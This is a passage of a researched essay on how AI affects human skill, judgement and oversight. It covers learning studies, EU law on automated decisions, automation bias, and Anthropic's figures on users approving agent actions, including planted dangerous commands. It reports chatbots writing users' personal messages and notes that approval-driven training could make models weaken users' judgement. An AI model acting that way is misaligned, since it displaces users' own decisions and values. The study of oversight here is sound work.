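How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the last fraction problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who had never had help. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start. Pay didn't depend on performance, so some may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot. The researchers tested people straight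 away, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

Liu and colleagues cite two trials from 2025 that measured later effects. In one, school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to guide them partly prevented this. In the other, undergraduates who used AI for their coursework remembered less when researchers tested them later.

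In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had a chat assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about four points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

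The four programmers who let the assistant write everything were the fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much on their own, but the results fit the difference Liu and colleagues found between hints and answers.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 participants, found a similar trade-off. Participants with ChatGPT scored 89% on the coding assessment, against 69% for those without it, but did worse on a quiz about the work, both immediately afterwards and later. Only 48% of them could recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the others. But forgetting a line is weak evidence of lost skill, because many good programmers forget their own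 code too.

The results are mixed. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had trained with a code generator did as well without it as those who had trained alone, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. They also had to modify code by hand during the training, which may be why they learned. If so, the benefit office could limit the loss of judgement by having new caseworkers decide a claim before they see the agent's recommendation. But this would take more time, and the office bought the agent to save time.

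### Skills people can do without

A lower score without AI matters only if somebody will need to manage without it. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of chatbot use by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, gives the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation. The researchers don't count this as disempowerment, because the navigator can still see the world accurately and act on their own values.

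The example is less simple than it sounds, since satellite signals can fail. A better test of whether people still need a skill is whether they use it to notice the machine's mistakes, to carry on without the machine, or to learn something else. Most office workers have calculators, so they don't need mental arithmetic for the first two purposes. It may still be needed for the third, because Liu and colleagues argue that children who never master fractions will struggle with algebra. The ability to find errors in code is clearly needed for the first purpose, as long as people are supposed to check what AI writes.

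Little is lost if the caseworker forgets how to add up an applicant's weekly hours. It matters more if she can no longer tell that "able to work regularly" fits badly with an illness that comes and goes, because she needs that skill to hear an appeal. Her successor may never learn it. The learning experiments concern people like the successor, who fail to gain a skill, while the colonoscopy studies mostly concern people who might lose one they already have. An office could easily go years without noticing that its new staff lack the skill, because its older staff would still be able to catch mistakes.

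Vallor worried about the loss of moral skill, which none of these experiments measured. Judging whether a rule is unfair to someone takes practice, as spotting a polyp does, but the two skills may fade at different rates. Nobody has shown that the results carry over to moral skill, though it is reasonable to worry that they do.

### Asking a chatbot what to say

*Who's in Charge?* gives some evidence about judgement in personal matters, drawn from 1.5 million everyday conversations with the chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. In one severe pattern, people asked what to write to a romantic partner and got complete messages, with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending them.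 They appeared to send the messages word for word, then came back for more.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message and writing "it wasn't me". They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample, but no signs that users had adopted moral judgements that weren't their own.

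These figures probably miss many cases, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice seldom go back to tell it. The study also covered only single conversations, so it could not track someone who asks about a quarrel every week for two years, which is the kind of habit Danaher's argument is about. It is also unclear what to compare the rates with, because people have always sent messages that a friend dictated and sometimes regretted them.

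Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Such conversations also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say why. An innocent explanation for the approval is that some people want to defer and are glad of the help. But it also makes it harder to rely on customers to reject assistants that weaken their judgement. A company that trains its model to win approval could unintentionally make it weaken users' judgement more often.

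### What people want to keep

If people resisted every machine decision, they would be unlikely to hand over too much. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested whether people resist algorithms in three experiments with 841 participants. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each option offered an expected profit of 3% or 21%, and either gave the participant the final say or took the money from their account automatically. These terms varied separately for the expert and the algorithm, so either could offer more profit or more control.

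Participants had no significant preference for the human as such. Across the experiments, which also covered dating, both control and benefits influenced their choices, and how much each counted depended on the topic. People seem to treat control as one good among others, which they will give up for a large enough benefit. This mildly supports the defence of delegation, which depends on people making such choices for themselves. But the money was imaginary, and the scenario told participants exactly how much control and profit they would get, whereas real customers rarely know either.

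Workers want to hand over some tasks and keep others. "Future of Work with AI Agents", published in 2025 by Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University, surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks they do in their jobs. Workers favoured having an AI agent take over 46% of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. They also rated how much human involvement they wanted, on a five-point scale from none to essential. In 45% of the occupations, workers most often chose the middle level, an equal partnership. On nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

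The experts' view of what is necessary will have changed as the technology has improved, but the workers' preference need not change with it, because people may want to keep a task that a machine does well. In the dishonesty experiments, 74% of the people who had tried both reporting their die rolls and delegating the task said they would rather do it themselves next time, even though it was tedious and hardly any money was at stake.

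The agents workers get depend partly on the people who build them. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM and had each rank five risks relevant to their own product. The developers put product and business risks first, such as poor performance or lost customers, and gave less attention to wider effects such as lost jobs and users' privacy. In the interviews, 19 raised inaccuracy, and eight worried that an agent would break the rules they had set for it.

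A caseworker's loss of judgement is also a wider effect, so it would probably rank low too, unless a customer complained. The developers may still care, but some thought such risks were outside their responsibilities, and many of the controls they had, such as requiring a person's approval, made the product less autonomous and therefore less useful to the buyer. The office that buys the benefit agent wants claims decided quickly. Unless it asks for an agent that keeps its caseworkers in practice, the developers have little reason to build one.

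### What people gain

Despite these losses, AI often helps people get more done. Shen and Tamkin cite studies in which call-centre workers with AI resolved 15% more customer problems, consultants completed 12% more tasks, and programmers finished a task about 56% faster. In Shen and Tamkin's own study, programmers with AI were not significantly faster, perhaps because some spent so long writing questions to the assistant.

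Saving time can also give people more control over their work. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, suggest that if AI writes comments on students' work, teachers could spend the time saved helping students use those comments. A caseworker with a few extra hours a week could phone applicants whose files are unclear, but her manager might give her more files instead.

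In most of the studies that Shen and Tamkin cite, less experienced workers gained the most from AI. In one exception, from Kenya, AI business advice helped the more successful small businesses and hurt the weaker ones. Shen and Tamkin point out that inexperienced workers should also be learning fastest, so a new caseworker might get the most help from the agent and lose the most practice. These gains may also last only while workers have access to AI. In one study, consultants without technical training could do more data science with AI, but lost the extra ability without it.

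Colonoscopy shows how hard it is to weigh the benefits of AI against any loss of doctors' skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If those figures held everywhere and the system were always on, patients would be better off even if their doctors had become worse at working without it. But several studies of ordinary practice, including one at Zhou's own hospital, found no improvement. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that some trials overstated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working unaided.

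### From assistants to agents

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people who had delegated a whole job to an agent. The program in the first dishonesty experiments followed a few simple rules, the language models in the later ones carried out a single instruction, and the colonoscopy system only draws boxes. The learning experiments and Anthropic's conversations involved chatbots, and the investors in the choice experiment were imagining an algorithm. The Stanford and IBM studies do concern agents, but they record what people want and worry about. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) noted in February that researchers had tested only a few networks of agents in healthcare.

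Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because a person who no longer has to work out what to ask does even less of the thinking. That seems likely for the skills the agent takes over, but less clear for planning, which Anthropic's figures on coding sessions suggest people still mostly do themselves. Someone who directs ten agents may get a lot of practice at deciding what is worth doing.

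Researchers would have to follow people for years to settle the matter. A government could randomly assign some benefit offices to let an agent decide claims, others to have it prepare files for caseworkers, and the rest to work without it. Every six months, caseworkers in all the offices would decide the same set of past claims unaided, including some in which the rules fit the applicant badly. A panel would mark their decisions without knowing which office each came from. The study should follow new recruits separately from experienced staff, and continue until some of the recruits are training others.

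To find out whether any skill caseworkers had lost was still needed, the researchers would also compare how many of the agent's real mistakes each office caught and how well it coped when the system was down. If caseworkers scored lower on the test but their offices still caught the mistakes and coped without the system, the loss would matter much less. To study responsibility, the researchers could check whether managers with an agent set vaguer goals in their instructions, and whether more eligible people lost their benefit as a result.

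The offices without an agent would have to keep their caseworkers for the whole study, even if the agent looked cheaper after six months. Otherwise the study would soon lose its comparison group.

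## Whether human oversight keeps a decision human

In many offices, an AI agent will propose a decision on each claim and a caseworker will approve it. Lawmakers like this arrangement because it seems to ensure that somebody has considered the applicant and can answer for the result. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the effects on people could be serious.

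*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports two reasons that legal scholars give for having a person intervene. Intervention protects people's dignity, since no fixed set of data captures everything a person is, and it serves as "an antidote to machine error". These reasons call for different kinds of intervention. A statistician who checks a sample of closed claims may catch many errors without thinking about any applicant as a person, while a caseworker may think hard about an applicant and still miss the agent's mistake.

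### What the overseer must be able to do

In "On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that effective overseers need enough power over the system, enough knowledge of what it is doing, self-control, and the right intentions. In the benefit office, the caseworker must be able to change a refusal before it takes effect, know what the agent left out as well as what it put in, and stay alert until the end of her shift. She must also want to get the decision right, which is harder if her manager treats every disagreement with the agent as a delay. Making her an "approver" on the scale of autonomy proposed by Feng and colleagues guarantees only the first of these conditions, power over the system.

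### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

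A benefit office would normally rely on such a law, so the applicant's protection depends heavily on her national parliament. German social law lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. The authority must still consider any relevant facts the person reports that the automated process would have missed. These could include the applicant's stairs. Because her file contains health data, Article 22 also requires either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

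Article 22 applies only when a decision is "solely" automated, which gives offices an incentive to have a person sign off on automated decisions. If a caseworker clicks "approve", the office can argue that the decision was not solely automated, and the applicant may lose the article's protection even if nobody has looked closely at the case. Data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines finalised in 2018, which say that the human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

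In December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender rejected the applicant after receiving the score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions. The court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on an automatically calculated score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA denied having made a decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

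By the same reasoning, the agent's recommendation might be the real decision about the benefit applicant if caseworkers nearly always follow it. But the court was worried about a gap between two companies, and it isn't clear how far the ruling applies when a recommendation is made and used within one office. The ruling still stood in December 2026, and the wording of Article 22 had not changed.

### Article 14 and the two omnibus laws

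The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies systems that decide who gets essential public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Another article requires the office using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

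This is much more useful than only requiring that a human decide. But people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it, and Article 14 sets no minimum time for each case.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the benefit agent, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the changes mainly affect deadlines and leave the Act's risk-based approach intact.

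A separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus and proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026, a compromise text for the member states restored the prohibition but kept the broader reading of the contract exception, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

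The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament has a position too. The change to the contract exception would matter more to someone refused a loan than to the benefit applicant, whose claim doesn't rest on a contract.

### What the Commission's advisers asked for

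On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its advisory group on ethics issued a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that the EU should not compromise its existing legislation. They say lower-risk uses of AI could go ahead faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and to learn from failures and near misses.

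This approach doesn't fit disability benefits well, because reversing a wrongful refusal can't undo the months the applicant spent without money for rent.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an educational charity, discusses whose agency such a statement protects. In its example, a housing clerk may change any place on a ranked list of applicants but has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. She can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants can't speak to her. The advisers' call for oversight could strengthen the clerk's position without helping the applicants.

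An earlier demand focused more directly on the people affected by AI decisions. Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026) reports that the ethicist Dorothea Winter urged the Commission in June to strengthen the right to human review of AI decisions. The applicant could invoke such a right herself, but she cannot control how carefully an official supervises the agent.

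### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, even though their system included human review. According to Amnesty International's "Xenophobic Machines" (2021), officials had to check the claims that a risk model flagged, but they were not told why it had given a claim a high score. They therefore had very little basis for disagreeing with the model, although they had the authority to do so.

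People tend to follow a machine even when they have all the evidence in front of them. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

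Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. A benefit office would therefore be unwise to rely on its senior caseworkers to catch the agent's mistakes.

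Better machines can make the overseer's job harder, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If the benefit agent improved, the caseworker would have fewer mistakes to find, but she might well catch a smaller share of them.

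In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found, however, that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that part of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to experts. That deference is still a problem, because an overseer who defers to the agent as she would to a respected colleague isn't checking its work.

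Overseers can also overrule a machine's correct decision. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If the agent is more accurate than the caseworkers, adding a person may mean that some applicants get a wrong decision where the agent alone would have been right. The case for human oversight would then rest more on dignity than on accuracy.

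### Whether applicants think the overseer makes it fair

Most of the experiments on felt respect compared a person deciding alone with a machine deciding alone. Yurrita and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, tested decisions made by a person and a machine together. They interviewed 21 people who rented out property to holidaymakers, then gave 223 participants a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. In some versions an AI system decided alone, and in others a person and the system decided together. The researchers also varied whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public.

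Participants rated the mixed arrangement higher for ability and benevolence, and apparently for integrity too. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own. Participants who rated the decision-maker higher for ability and integrity also thought the process fairer, and these two qualities seemed to explain why adding a person made it look fairer. If that holds for benefit claims, applicants may care more about an overseer's competence and honesty than her kindness. This would fit poorly with some arguments against machine decisions, which emphasize mercy.

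The study measured people's impressions of an imaginary city office, so it can't show that the person in the scenario would have caught any mistakes. Earlier results are mixed, and Yurrita and colleagues cite two studies in which people thought a process no fairer when a human supervised the algorithm, either in every case or only when the algorithm was unsure. They advise public bodies to design the work so that the officials who deal with citizens can actually intervene. Otherwise, an office could gain a reputation for fairness by having a human overseer, even if that person never changes a decision.

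### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed figures on how people supervise AI agents come from programming. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that users of its coding agent tend to stop reviewing each action as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

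These users may have become better supervisors, who save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. They may also have had more to interrupt, because a user who no longer approves each step can only object once the agent is at work. The text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026) adds that some people may have been changing a setting they never liked, since the product originally asked for approval of every action.

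Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That alone proves little, since most of the requests were probably harmless. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

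An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published these results to explain why it was making that check the default in place of human approval. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. A caseworker deciding a sick woman's income might take more care than a hired tester doing a practice exercise, but the caseworker would face the same repetition.

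People examined plans much more closely, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposed before starting work. The difference suggests that people use their judgement more when asked what should happen than when asked to approve the next step, though some may have rejected plans just because they changed their minds about what they wanted.

### A caseworker's day

In a hypothetical example, a caseworker reviews 120 of the agent's decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her four minutes for each. If 5% are wrong, that is six decisions a day. If she catches one in three, she corrects two, and the other four go out under her name. Over 220 working days, she approves 880 wrong decisions, which the office can describe as human decisions.

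Her manager would have trouble noticing this from her approval rate. Assuming she never overrules a correct decision, she approves 118 of the 120, or about 98%. A flawless reviewer would approve 95%, and someone who never opened a file would approve 100%. To find out how many mistakes she catches, the office could plant some wrong decisions among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and make sure none of the planted letters reached an applicant.

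It could also organise the work differently. Suppose that reading a file properly takes half an hour and reveals any mistake, and that 40 of the day's decisions are refusals, including four of the six mistakes.

| Arrangement | Caseworkers needed | Mistakes corrected per day | Mistakes left standing per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes on every decision | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Full reading of 16 files picked at random | 1 | 0.8 on average | 5.2 on average |
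| Full reading of every refusal | 2.5 | 4 | 2, both of them wrongly granted claims |
| Full reading of every file | 7.5 | 6 | 0 |

Random audits do worst on this count, but the table covers only one day. In twenty working days, the auditor reads 320 files and finds about 16 mistakes. If half of them occur because the agent treats a missing hospital report as a sign of good health, the manager can change that rule. The agent then makes three mistakes a day instead of six, and the office can reopen past refusals made for the same reason.

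The four-minute reviewer would have corrected 40 mistakes in the same period, and the office could learn from those corrections too if someone collected them. But they would cover only mistakes that a person can see in four minutes. She might never notice a missing report, because nothing on the screen points to it. From a random audit with full reading, the office can also learn how often the agent is wrong, which it can't learn from her corrections.

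### Reviewing decisions or setting rules

A decision is a person's own work to the extent that their judgement could have changed it. By this measure, the four-minute reviewer's two corrections are her own work, but the 118 decisions she approved hardly are. People who write the agent's rules and audit the results decide no individual case, but they settle questions that affect hundreds of cases, such as whether someone with two bad days a week can work "regularly". Without a rule, the agent would settle that question itself, and an audit lets people see its answer and reject it. Using a caseworker's day to set rules and audit samples therefore gives human judgement more influence over what the office does than using it for four-minute reviews, even though a person's name appears on fewer letters.

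Putting a caseworker's name on the letter can also harm the caseworker. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it rather than a driver. A caseworker with four minutes per file is in that position. Her signature seems to close the responsibility gap, but it does so by making her answer for an arrangement she didn't choose.

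Ben Green reaches a similar conclusion in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. This would put the burden of proof on the manager who wants the agent. While the office gathered its evidence, applicants would go on waiting for overworked caseworkers.

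Rules and audits have a serious weakness from the applicant's point of view. On Susienka's account, somebody should bear the moral weight of refusing this particular woman, but an auditor who reads 16 files out of 120 will probably never open hers, even if the rules are accurate. Having a caseworker read every refusal in full before it goes out would come much closer to meeting that demand. In the invented office, this takes 2.5 caseworkers, a third of the number needed to read every file. The agent could still grant the other claims by itself, since few people object when a claim is approved without human deliberation.

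The caseworker would have to be free to disagree with the software, and her manager would have to accept that some days she gets through only twelve files. If the office won't pay for that, it should tell the applicant that software refused her application and nobody read her file. A letter saying so would give the applicant a stronger case for protection under Article 22 than one signed by a hurried caseworker.
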